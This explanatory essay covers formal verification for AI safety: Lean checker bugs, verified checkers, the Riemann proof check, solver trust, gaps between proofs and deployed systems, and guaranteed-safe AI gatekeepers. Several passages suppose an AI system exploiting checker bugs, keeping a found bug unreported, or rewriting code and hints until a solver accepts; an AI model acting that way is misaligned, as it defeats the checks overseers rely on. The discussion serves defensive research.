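The checkers' chances of having an exploitable bug aren't independent either. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the kernel's. Programmers who write their own code may still misread the same rule in the same way, and anyone can use the same AI model to search every checker for bugs. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each checker's 10% chance come from a cause that all three share. The probability that all three have an exploitable bug is then just over 2%, about twenty times what it would be if the chances were independent. Adding more checkers can't bring it below 2% if they share the same cause.

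Data from the Lean Kernel Arena, a website where the Lean project tests and ranks proof checkers, suggest that checkers' mistakes often have shared causes. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The site tests each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, making 29 such mistakes in total. That averages about 0.3 mistakes per invalid proof, but six checkers accepted the same one. Five tests whose names mention nested types accounted for 16 of the 29 mistakes.

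The six checkers are not entirely separate, since two pairs of them have nearly the same name. People did not rely on any of the nine for the Riemann proof. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests are public and the bugs that matter most are those nobody has written a test for yet.

Even so, the Collatz case shows that a second checker helps. The prover needed two different bugs, and nanoda accepted the proof only in a version that was a week out of date.

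### Isolating the author's code

Checking a downloaded proof can also be dangerous, because a Lean file is a program and building it runs whatever code the author included. When the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein published a Lean proof of his own, he warned in *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the proof could spoil the verification or destroy the user's files.

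The usual defence is to export the proof. Lean writes every definition, theorem and proof to a file in the kernel's minimal language. The file contains no executable code, so a checker can read it on a machine that has never run the author's code. Nobody has to trust the exporting program much either, because the checker will most likely reject a garbled proof, and comparing the exported theorem with the intended statement will reveal whether the file proves something else.

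The Lean FRO's tool comparator checks a proof against a theorem that the user has stated in a separate file. It builds the author's proof in a sandbox, which isolates the code from everything else, and exports the proof. It then checks that the exported proof is valid, proves the intended theorem and uses only axioms the user has allowed.

This defeats Hulin's bug, which required code running alongside the kernel. It also defeats the Trail of Bits proof, provided the user allows only the three standard axioms. It did not defeat the Collatz bug, because the flaw was in a definition, and definitions are part of the export. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 therefore advise anyone who might receive dishonest proofs to install the latest nanoda as well.

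### Checkers with a proof of their own

A proof can show, at least in part, that a checker has no bugs, which testing can't do. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about its code. It is a complete checker, 20% to 50% slower than the official one, and can check all of Mathlib. In a later version of his paper, Carneiro reports that he has proved parts of the kernel correct and that the work has exposed one soundness bug. His proofs can't have covered the part with the Collatz bug, or he would have found that too.

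By November 2026 there were two more ambitious attempts, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust). In the statement about the Riemann proof quoted in Mint (2026), the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative note that each has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what we can prove about a proof checker, because a consistent logic strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose we proved in Lean, from Lean's own axioms alone, that a checker accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts a proof of `False`. It would follow that no valid proof of `False` exists, so we would have proved Lean's consistency in Lean. By Gödel's theorem, this is possible only if Lean is inconsistent.

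Any correctness proof for a Lean checker must therefore either assume something stronger than Lean's axioms, such as the existence of a suitable model of set theory, or cover only part of Lean. Lean sorts its types into levels, each large enough to contain the ones below, and any single proof uses only finitely many of them. In principle, one can use higher levels to show that proofs confined to lower ones are safe.

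The concession matters little in practice. The failures of 2026 happened because code didn't follow the rules, and a correctness proof addresses that problem by showing that the checker is sound if the rules are. Gödel's theorem leaves open the possibility that the rules contain a contradiction, but nobody has found one.

A more important limit is that the correctness proof is itself a Lean proof that has to be checked, and a broken checker might well accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Other checkers should therefore verify it too. The arena's tests include the con-leche library, presumably with its correctness proof, and the official kernel and nanoda both accept the library.

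The other limit is that the theorem is about con-leche's code as Lean's logic defines it, while the program that runs is a compiled version, and Trail of Bits had just shown that the two can differ. So a verified checker still relies on the compiler and the machine, but no longer on thousands of lines of checking code being free of mistakes. It may also refuse input that uses features it doesn't support, as con-leche did for three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones in the arena. Refusals are inconvenient but can't let a false theorem through.

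### Checking the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through nearly all of these defences. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that on 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge released the proof, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". He asked whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The joint statement of the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November covered the same four points, according to menow.fr.

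The statement was Mathlib's own formula, so there was little to dispute about it. On the second question, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the library without finding an error. Andrew Sutherland at MIT published a log of his own checks, which included a rebuild on a machine with no network connection. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the rebuild reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. If the code had fetched something from the internet while compiling, or if a processor had made a random error, the two files would probably have differed.

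For the third question, two comparison tools confirmed that the library's five main theorems were the intended ones. Sutherland also found that all five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out both the `shortcut` trick and the kind of proof that Trail of Bits published.

The fourth question took the most computing. The table shows the state of Sutherland's log on 22 November, according to ENTER.CO, Xataka, HeadTopics and iXBT.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

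| Checker | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel (C++) | each of the 175,187 modules separately | accepted |
| Official kernel (C++) | the whole export | still running |
| nanoda (Rust) | the whole export | accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche (Lean) | the whole export | accepted |
| lean4lean (Lean) | each module separately | accepted, five after a rerun with a higher computing limit |

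The joint statement also names con-ron among the checkers. The unfinished run is a small gap, since the official kernel had already accepted every module. lean4lean shares code with the official kernel, so its agreement adds less than the table suggests, but nanoda and con-leche are strong evidence. A false proof would have to exploit one undiscovered bug in the official kernel and another in nanoda at the same time. It would also have to get past con-leche, which could fail only through a flaw in the compiler, the machine or the assumptions of its correctness proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was about zero.

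Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, agreed that the formal proof is very likely correct but added that no human understands it yet. Mathematicians consider this a serious shortcoming, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The lack of human understanding doesn't matter for premise 5, which requires only that the theorem be true.

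The Riemann check supports premise 5 for proofs that are checked the same way. A company or regulator could automate most of the process. The 28 minutes on 80 threads come to at most 37 hours of processor time, which is little for 17 million lines, and proofs about ordinary programs are far smaller.

But if somebody finds another kernel bug, mathematicians can fix it, check the Riemann proof again and withdraw the theorem if the proof fails. A gatekeeper for an AI system's output often can't correct its mistakes this way. In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, a gatekeeper protects a DNA synthesiser, and fixing a bug is too late once the gatekeeper has let a dangerous virus through. Lean's users had the Collatz bug on their machines until 28 July, and an AI system that found it earlier and didn't report it could have exploited it until then. Verified checkers help most here because they remove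 implementation bugs before anyone discovers them.

### Dafny, Verus and the solvers behind them

Much verified software has a weaker guarantee than this. Dafny and Verus translate the program, its specification and the programmer's hints into logical questions for an SMT solver, usually Z3, and normally don't produce a proof for a small kernel to check. For the infusion pump, the question would be whether any values of `limit` and `rate` make `cap limit rate` greater than `limit`. If the solver reports that there are none, Dafny accepts the program as correct, and ordinarily nothing checks the solver's answer.

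So the user has to trust the translation and the whole solver. Z3 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, compared with several thousand in Lean's kernel. De Moura created Z3 before Lean, and slides that Lean published in June 2026 describe proofs by solver as too brittle for whole programs. Ochem had this problem when a new version of his prover could no longer complete an old proof. Such a failure wastes time, but the user finds out about it. If a solver instead wrongly reports that there are no counterexamples, the user sees the same success message as for a correct program.

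An AI system that writes the program and the hints also shapes the questions the solver receives, and it can keep rewriting the program and hints until the solver gives the answer the system needs. The system may not need a solver bug. Dafny and Verus both have an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, much as an extra axiom does in Lean. A gatekeeper can reject any program that contains an `assume` statement, but detecting a program that exploits a fault deep inside the solver is much harder.

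In the 2025 tests by Bursuc and colleagues, models did far better in Dafny than in Lean, so the proofs that were easiest to get also required the most trust. This trade-off is probably less severe now that Lean scores have risen.

Some solvers can also back their yes-or-no answer with a certificate, a written record of their reasoning that is hard to find but easy to check. A small program or Lean's kernel can then verify it. Lean's `omega` tactic already works this way. Certificates take extra time to produce and check, so programmers who verify their own code in good faith may reasonably do without them. The extra time is justified, though, when the code and hints come from a system trained to get programs accepted.

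## What a proof about a program leaves out

Premise 6 is that the formal model matches the system that runs. A proof about a program concerns a mathematical description of it, but the program runs on a physical chip, which can behave differently from the description. This problem hardly arises in mathematics, because the number 7 in a Lean proof is whatever Lean's definitions make it, and there is no separate 7 for the definitions to get wrong.

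For example, suppose the infusion pump's chip stores each rate in 16 bits, and the compiled `cap` reads those bits as a signed number, from −32,768 to 32,767. The AI requests a rate of 40,000 when the limit is 500. `cap` reads the 16 bits for 40,000 as −25,536, which is below 500, and passes them on unchanged. If the motor's driver reads the bits as an unsigned number, the pump runs at 40,000, eighty times the limit. The theorem `cap_safe` is still true, because it is about natural numbers, not 16-bit ones.

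The trusted computing base of running software is usually much larger than that of a mathematical proof. It includes the unverified code around the verified part, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the processor.

### A verified compression library

lean-zip is a good test of premise 6 because somebody attacked it soon after the proof was finished. It is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that compresses data in countless systems. At the core of zlib is the DEFLATE algorithm, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes.

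Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO ran the project with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation, which then passed zlib's existing test suite. Its key properties were then stated as theorems and proved. The last step, still unfinished in February, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

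De Moura writes that the AI needed minimal human guidance. Liang (2026), in *Why Lean?*, describes a larger human role, in which an expert decided what to prove and diagnosed the deeper failures. Liang counts about 660 AI sessions between February and April 2026, and 20,606 lines of specifications and proofs. Writing the decompressor took four sessions, and proving it correct took 25.

This is the main theorem as Lean presented it in June, with comments added:

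```lean
theorem zlib_decompressSingle_compress
    (data : ByteArray)                     -- for any data,
    (level : UInt8)                        -- any compression level
    (maxOutputSize : Nat)                  -- and any output limit
    (hsize : data.size ≤ maxOutputSize) :  -- that the data fits within,
    ZlibDecode.decompressSingle            -- decompressing
      (ZlibEncode.compress data level)     -- the compressed data
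      maxOutputSize = .ok data             -- gives back the original
```

In February the theorem covered only data under one gibibyte. De Moura calls that bound an artifact of the proof. Lean's logic accepts only functions that are certain to stop, and a common shortcut is to give a function a counter, called fuel, that falls with each step. The AI chose a bound that let it complete the proof with the fuel available. Liang instead describes the bound as a guard against zip bombs, tiny files that expand to fill a computer's memory. In the June version the caller sets the limit instead, which still protects against zip bombs.

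The blogger kirancodes then tried to break the library with a Claude agent, first removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known flaws in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults in the code written in Lean, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

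One fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ library that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, the sum for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 came to 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read a file of any length into them, overwriting the memory beyond them. Attackers use faults like this to take over computers. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it if the header gave the size of the compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The developers fixed the fault in April, and according to the release notes in Lean (2026), the runtime now reports that it is out of memory instead.

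The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP headers. The parser did not check the size given in a header against the length of the file. When that size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary unzip tool handles such a file. No theorems had been proved about the parser. It also helped expose the fault in the runtime by passing the size on unchecked.

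Neither fault makes the theorem false. In Lean's logic a byte array is a sequence of bytes that takes up no memory, so the functions in the theorem cannot run out of memory or write past the end of an array. When the developers fixed the runtime, no proof had to change. But an attacker who crashes a server does the same harm whether or not the faulty part of the program had a proof.

Fuzzing of this kind mainly finds crashes and memory faults. It could easily miss an error that made the decompressor quietly return the wrong bytes, which the theorem rules out. So lean-zip needed both the proof and the fuzzing.

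### From source code to processor

The code that people prove things about may not be the code that a company builds and ships. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in releases of liblzma, another compression library. A build script that was in the release archives but not in the public repository extracted malicious code from test files and added it to the library. A proof about the published C functions would still have been valid.

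*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports proofs about 22 of the library's existing C functions. AI agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people controlled the models and specifications. The work exposed one case of undefined behaviour in the C code, meaning that the language's rules allow anything to happen. The proofs assume that callers meet each function's stated conditions and that certain other functions satisfy their contracts.

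Verifying an existing C program is harder than rewriting it in Lean, but people are more likely to run the verified C program. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes a Zstandard decoder written in Lean. Language models proved strong properties of one of its core functions in about 20 minutes, but the decoder was ten times slower than the standard tool. Users who need speed will keep the C version, which the Lean proofs don't cover.

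The next layer is the compiler. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one author, directing parallel AI agents, moved it to Lean in about six weeks. GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours improving the Lean version and cut the running time of compiled programs by 11.7% on 29 small tests and 6.9% on ten larger ones. These gains matter because Liang estimates that programs lose 10% to 20% of their speed when built with a verified compiler.

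Some projects avoid trusting the ordinary compiler in other ways. SampCert, a library Amazon uses in a commercial product, adds random noise to protect people's privacy in published statistics. It has its own tool for turning Lean into runnable code, so its users trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler. The evm-asm project consists of programs written directly in machine instructions and theorems about them, with AI agents doing much of the work.

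Compiled code depends on a runtime. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, includes a verified garbage collector, which recycles memory that a program no longer needs. Most languages, including Lean, rely on unverified runtimes.

Most programs also run on an operating system with millions of lines of unverified code. seL4 is the best-known exception, and the project lists every assumption behind its proof in *What the Proofs Assume*. The table follows that list and adds a judgement about whether proofs could replace each assumption.

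| Assumption | Detail | Could a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | about 340 lines on ARM processors | yes, other groups have verified such code |
| Boot code is correct | about 1,200 lines | yes, the team verified part of the way for an earlier version |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | these must not affect what the kernel computes | yes, in principle |
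| Devices that access memory directly don't overwrite the kernel | disk and network controllers, for example | partly, by verifying their drivers |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | the proof does not cover timing | partly |
| The hardware works | nobody has tampered with it, and it is within its operating conditions | only for its design |

The team makes another, subtler assumption about virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory. Virtual memory can also affect how the kernel accesses its own memory, so people had to work out the conditions under which this is harmless. The proof shows that those conditions hold, but no machine has checked that the list of conditions is complete.

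The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. On some types of processor, the team now uses an automatic tool to compare the compiled kernel with the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the linker, which joins compiled pieces together. The tool relies partly on SMT solvers, including Z3, which the team acknowledges give less assurance than Isabelle.

*Granite* (2026) presents a proof that a design for a RISC-V processor, a type with an open instruction set, meets a contract of about 700 lines. The contract sets out what each instruction does and what an observer could learn from its timing. With the proof, nobody has to trust the design itself, but they still have to trust, among other things, the contract, a model of the memory system and the program that writes out the design in the language chip makers use. If someone connects the processor to verified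 software, they no longer have to trust the contract either, because a mistake in it would make either the processor's proof or the software's proof fail.

### Where testers have found faults

In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler gives a different answer, it probably has a bug. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point, including CompCert. The wrong code in CompCert came from parts without a proof, and its verified optimization passes had no bugs, as kirancodes notes. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only compiler in which the team could no longer find wrong code.

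In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

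The same year, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the handshake in which a phone and a Wi-Fi router agree on an encryption key. Other researchers had proved years earlier that the key stays secret, and KRACK doesn't reveal it. The attacker replays one of the handshake's messages, which makes the phone install the same key again. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, so the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic. The proof did not model when a device installs the key.

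*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that verification missed in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that mishandled byte order on certain machines and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four need a different explanation. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by someone closely involved in libcrux, accepts that bugs have repeatedly appeared in wrappers and interface code but maintains that large verified components have remained free of them.

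| Layer | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Specification or model | three of the 16 in distributed systems; KRACK |
| Unverified code beside verified code | eleven of the 16; CompCert's unverified parts; nine of Kobeissi's 13; lean-zip's archive parser |
| Verification tools | two of the 16 |
| Runtime library | one, in Lean |
| Processor | none |

The last row reflects where people looked, because fuzzing a compression library is not a way to test a processor. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit processors working as designed. When a processor wrongly guesses which instructions come next, the instructions it started by mistake leave traces in its caches that can reveal secrets.

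### A smaller place for faults to hide

The best demonstration that partial proofs are useful came from HACMS, a DARPA programme started in 2012. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to divide the helicopter's mission computer into compartments. In a test, professional attackers who knew the system well started with control of the compartment that ran the camera. In six weeks, they failed to break out and disturb the rest of the aircraft.

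Much of the software on board had no proof, including the software in the attackers' compartment. The design worked because the proof covered the boundaries between compartments, so a fault inside one did little harm elsewhere. This was a single exercise, and attackers with other methods might have done better. The boundaries also have to be in the right place. According to seL4's documentation, the security proofs depend on someone configuring the system correctly.

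The seL4 team argues that a complete list of assumptions is valuable in itself, because reviewers can use it to decide where to look. On ARM, they can concentrate on the unverified boot and assembly code, which is about 1,540 lines, or roughly a sixth of the kernel.

Liang is more pessimistic and describes something close to a conservation law, in which verifying one layer makes the boundary next to it the most attractive target. This describes attackers' behavior well, but the number of faults isn't conserved. Suppose a system has 100,000 lines of code and an average of one exploitable fault per 10,000 lines, or ten in total. If faults occur independently, the chance that it has none is about 0.005%. If a proof removes the faults from 90% of the code, one remains on average, and the chance of none rises to 37%. But the last 10% often consists of interfaces and low-level code, which are harder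 to get right. If faults are five times as common there, the chance of none falls to 0.7%. Proof still helps a great deal, but an attacker who can search all the unverified code will probably find a fault.

AI makes that search easier. According to Galois's *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, which sells formal verification, concludes that defenders should prove whole classes of faults impossible instead of racing to find them. The same models can search the unverified parts of a verified system for faults, so partial verification may protect a system for less time than it did when HACMS ended.

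### Which layers proofs could take over

Parsers, wrappers, runtimes and boot code are all programs, and many have fairly clear specifications. Proofs that take little effort to produce could cover much of this code. In lean-zip, a formal contract for the runtime's memory function would have required callers to show that n + 24 is less than 2⁶⁴. The archive parser could not have met that condition without first checking the size in the header, so trying to prove it would have exposed both faults.

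Joining the layers is harder. De Moura argues that verified components compose because each has a proof against a shared specification. This is right when the specification is shared and covers what matters about the combination. Liang gives a counterexample from Ethereum, a network that runs programs handling money. Even if every basic operation has a proof, a program can still call a second program that calls back before the first has updated its balances. To rule this out, someone has to state and prove a property of the whole sequence.

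Proofs about programs also have practical limits. ImperialViolet describes an attempt to let AI optimize machine code freely, with a proof that each fast version matched the Lean original. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several language models could get it to scale. One of the tool's own small examples needed more memory than the author's computer had. The seL4 team believes that proofs could in theory replace its assumptions about low-level code, but sees significant scientific challenges in combining those proofs in a single framework. Making proofs easier to produce would help, but people first need compatible models of the different layers.

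Some assumptions will remain even if proofs take no effort to produce. Granite's proof covers a processor's design, not the chip that a factory makes from it. An attacker can learn secrets by measuring a chip's power consumption or the radio waves it gives off. A proof that the chip leaks nothing this way depends on a physical model, which engineers have to test by measurement. A kernel's proof also assumes that memory keeps what the kernel wrote there, but in the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change.

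A proof doesn't rule out mistakes by the people who operate the system. An administrator can give a program permissions it shouldn't have, and a verified kernel will enforce them. A theorem can cover how the pump responds to any weight a nurse enters, including a rule that it must flag an entry of 700 kilograms. But if the nurse types 90 instead of 70, the pump will accept the entry because 90 kilograms is a plausible weight, and the patient may get too much of the drug even though every layer works as specified.

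## Guaranteed-safe AI and its need for a model of the world

The theorem `cap_safe` would still be true if the pump contained the wrong drug, because it is about two numbers, not the patient. The most ambitious plans for provably safe AI promise something about what the system does to people, so for the pump they would need a mathematical description of the patient. They also depend on premise 7, that the properties people can state and prove are the ones that would make an AI system safe.

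### Three components and their levels

Dalrymple and colleagues call this description a world model. They define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

- The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the cautious side by allowing more outcomes than can really happen.
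- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The AI system itself can be as opaque as its developers like, because the guarantee concerns only the effects of what it does.

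Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | natural language that a black-box AI interprets | standardised tests |
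| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for a few simple properties | randomised tests of a stated property |
| 4 | models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | fuzzing from outside |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
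| 6 | | hand-written and comprehensive | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything humans might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a known bound on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a sound bound on the chance of failure, including a formal proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

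"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. It places machine-checked proofs at level 9 and considers them sufficient because people only have to understand the checker. Most testing of AI models today is at levels 1 to 4. Autonomous formalization could therefore greatly improve the verifier, but it does nothing directly for the world model or the safety specification.

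A guarantee can reach high levels and still be narrow. `cap_safe` holds whatever the patient is like, so it needs no world model, which puts it at level 5 on the world-model scale. Its specification is at level 3, and its proof is short enough for level 10 on the verification scale. But the AI can still choose a bad dose under the limit.

Instead of modelling the world, we could try to understand the AI system's own decision rule and prove that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world is often easier to describe than the decision rule, though they accept that this varies by domain. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy that plays chess well, but few domains have rules as clear.

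### How a gatekeeper works

A gatekeeper uses the three components together. Its most detailed design comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, where David Dalrymple directed a programme on the subject. In *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), domain experts first write the world model and the specification with help from AI systems, while people audit every change. In his diagram, these AI systems have roughly human ability at most. The system that searches for proofs may be far stronger, because a formally verified checker examines everything it produces.

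His example of a specification is a bound on the harm that the AI system causes:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To evaluate this, the verifier compares the same events in the world model with and without the AI's actions, so harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count. An AI that does nothing always passes, just as `lazySort` always returned a list in order, so there must also be a separate requirement that the AI be useful. People also have to choose the baseline carefully. Doing nothing is dangerous for a patient who needs the drug, so a better baseline for the pump might be the rate that the doctor set.

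With the model and specification in place, the gatekeeper works in five steps:

1. The AI system proposes an action, such as a dose, or a whole controller that will choose actions from then on.
2. It supplies a certificate showing that the probability of harm in the world model stays below the bound.
3. The checker accepts or rejects the certificate. After a rejection, the AI can try again.
4. If no certificate passes in time, a simpler backup system takes over.
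5. While the AI's proposal is in use, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree.

The backup matters because switching a system off isn't always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't just stop mid-journey. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it needs a new proof, since short periods are easier to reason about.

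Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that makes the periods very short. The proof only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the next two steps or so, not that the AI's controller is safe forever. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and the backup slows it at 8 metres per second squared, which stops it in 25 metres. If the AI makes a decision every tenth of a second, the car covers another 4 metres in two steps at constant speed. The gatekeeper therefore only has to confirm that at least 29 metres of road ahead are clear, and if it can't, the backup starts braking.

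### Keeping a power grid at 50 hertz

Dalrymple's plan mentions balancing electricity grids as a possible demonstration. In much of the world, grid current alternates at 50 hertz (cycles per second). When people use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If the frequency strays too far, equipment disconnects to protect itself, which can cause a blackout. The numbers below are illustrative and much simpler than those of a real grid.

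The specification is that on any given day, the chance that the frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz is less than 10⁻⁴. The world model makes these assumptions:

- A shortfall of 1 gigawatt lowers the frequency by 0.2 hertz every second, and a surplus raises it at the same rate.
- Ordinary fluctuations never exceed 0.25 gigawatts.
- The grid has 20 power stations of 1 gigawatt each. Each fails without warning about once in 200 days, independently of the others, and operators need ten minutes to replace its output.

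An AI system proposes that large batteries supply 2.5 gigawatts for every hertz below 50, and absorb power at the same rate above 50, adjusting once a second. Let x be the frequency's current distance from 50 hertz and d the shortfall before the batteries help. After one second, the distance is

x + 0.2 × (−2.5x − d) = 0.5x − 0.2d.

If x is between −0.5 and 0.5 and the shortfall (or surplus) is at most 1.25 gigawatts, the new distance is at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The frequency is therefore in range after one second and, by the same argument, after every later second. Being in range is an invariant, like those in the proofs about loops.

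A shortfall of 1.25 gigawatts covers ordinary fluctuations plus the loss of one station. The controller can fail only if a second station goes down before operators replace the first. A station fails about once every ten days. The chance that one of the other 19 fails within ten minutes of that failure is 19/200 × 10/1,440, or about 0.00066. The daily risk is a tenth of that, about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the checker accepts the certificate.

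The monitor tracks the real grid. According to the model, the frequency can fall from 50 hertz by at most 0.25 hertz in one second. Suppose it drops to 49.7 in that time. This is still within the limits, but the model's assumptions must be wrong, so the monitor signals the backup to disconnect 2 gigawatts of factories that have agreed to this. If that takes a second, the batteries meanwhile keep the frequency at about 49.55, and it then recovers. But if two stations fail at once, the frequency falls to about 49.3 before the factories disconnect.

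A strong theorem prover supplies only part of this guarantee:

| Part of the guarantee | Does a strong prover supply it? |
|---|---|
| The choice of 49.5 to 50.5 hertz and 10⁻⁴ | no, engineers and regulators decide |
| The effect of a 1-gigawatt shortfall on the frequency | no, it comes from measurements |
| How often stations fail, and whether they fail independently | no, it comes from records and judgement |
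| The proof that the frequency stays in range | yes |
| The proof that the risk is below 10⁻⁴ under these assumptions | yes |
| Accurate readings and batteries that respond in time | no, engineers have to test and monitor the equipment |

This guarantee is most likely to fail in the rows marked "no". If the readings reach the batteries one second late, losing a single station during the largest ordinary shortfall lowers the frequency to about 49.4 Hz within three seconds. If one station failure in a hundred immediately brings down another, perhaps because both rely on the same power line, the daily risk is about 10⁻³, ten times the limit. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that stations fail independently.

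We can't tell from records alone whether they do. To keep the total risk below 10⁻⁴, fewer than about one in 2,900 failures can be linked in this way. Being 95% confident of that would require about 8,800 failures with no linked ones, which would take about 240 years at 36 failures a year.

A more cautious model can avoid some of these problems. The proof above also works if a shortfall of 1 gigawatt lowers the frequency by anything up to 0.4 hertz per second, so engineers need only an upper limit on this figure. They could also drop the assumption of independence and require the controller to survive any two failures at once. Batteries that supply 4.5 gigawatts per hertz would be enough, but they would need a capacity of 2.25 gigawatts instead of 1.25. When proofs take little effort, engineers can try many cautious models and compare their costs, but they still have to decide whether the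 extra gigawatt is worth paying for.

### An AI that gives advice

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system how to alter a virus so that it carries a therapeutic gene into liver cells. The system proposes a reply of a few paragraphs. To certify that sending the reply is safe, the verifier needs a world model that predicts what the altered virus would do in a human body and how the researcher, or anyone else who sees the reply, would use it.

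In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build the biological part of a world model soon. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of an unusually simple cell, which modeled 2 billion atoms over 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and an infection can last for weeks.

Ammann replies that safety doesn't require so much precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check that none of its proteins would let it into a human cell. That means comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling a patch of membrane only about 200 nanometres across. The model would predict some infections that wouldn't really happen, but it would miss none.

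This test is cautious in the same way as a shortfall limit for the grid, and it has a drawback too. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and our researcher's virus is useful because it enters human cells. A sequence that makes bacteria release a toxin might still pass, since it harms people without a virus entering their cells. Ammann suggests adding a library of antibodies against each dangerous protein but accepts that the scheme is too hard for current capabilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

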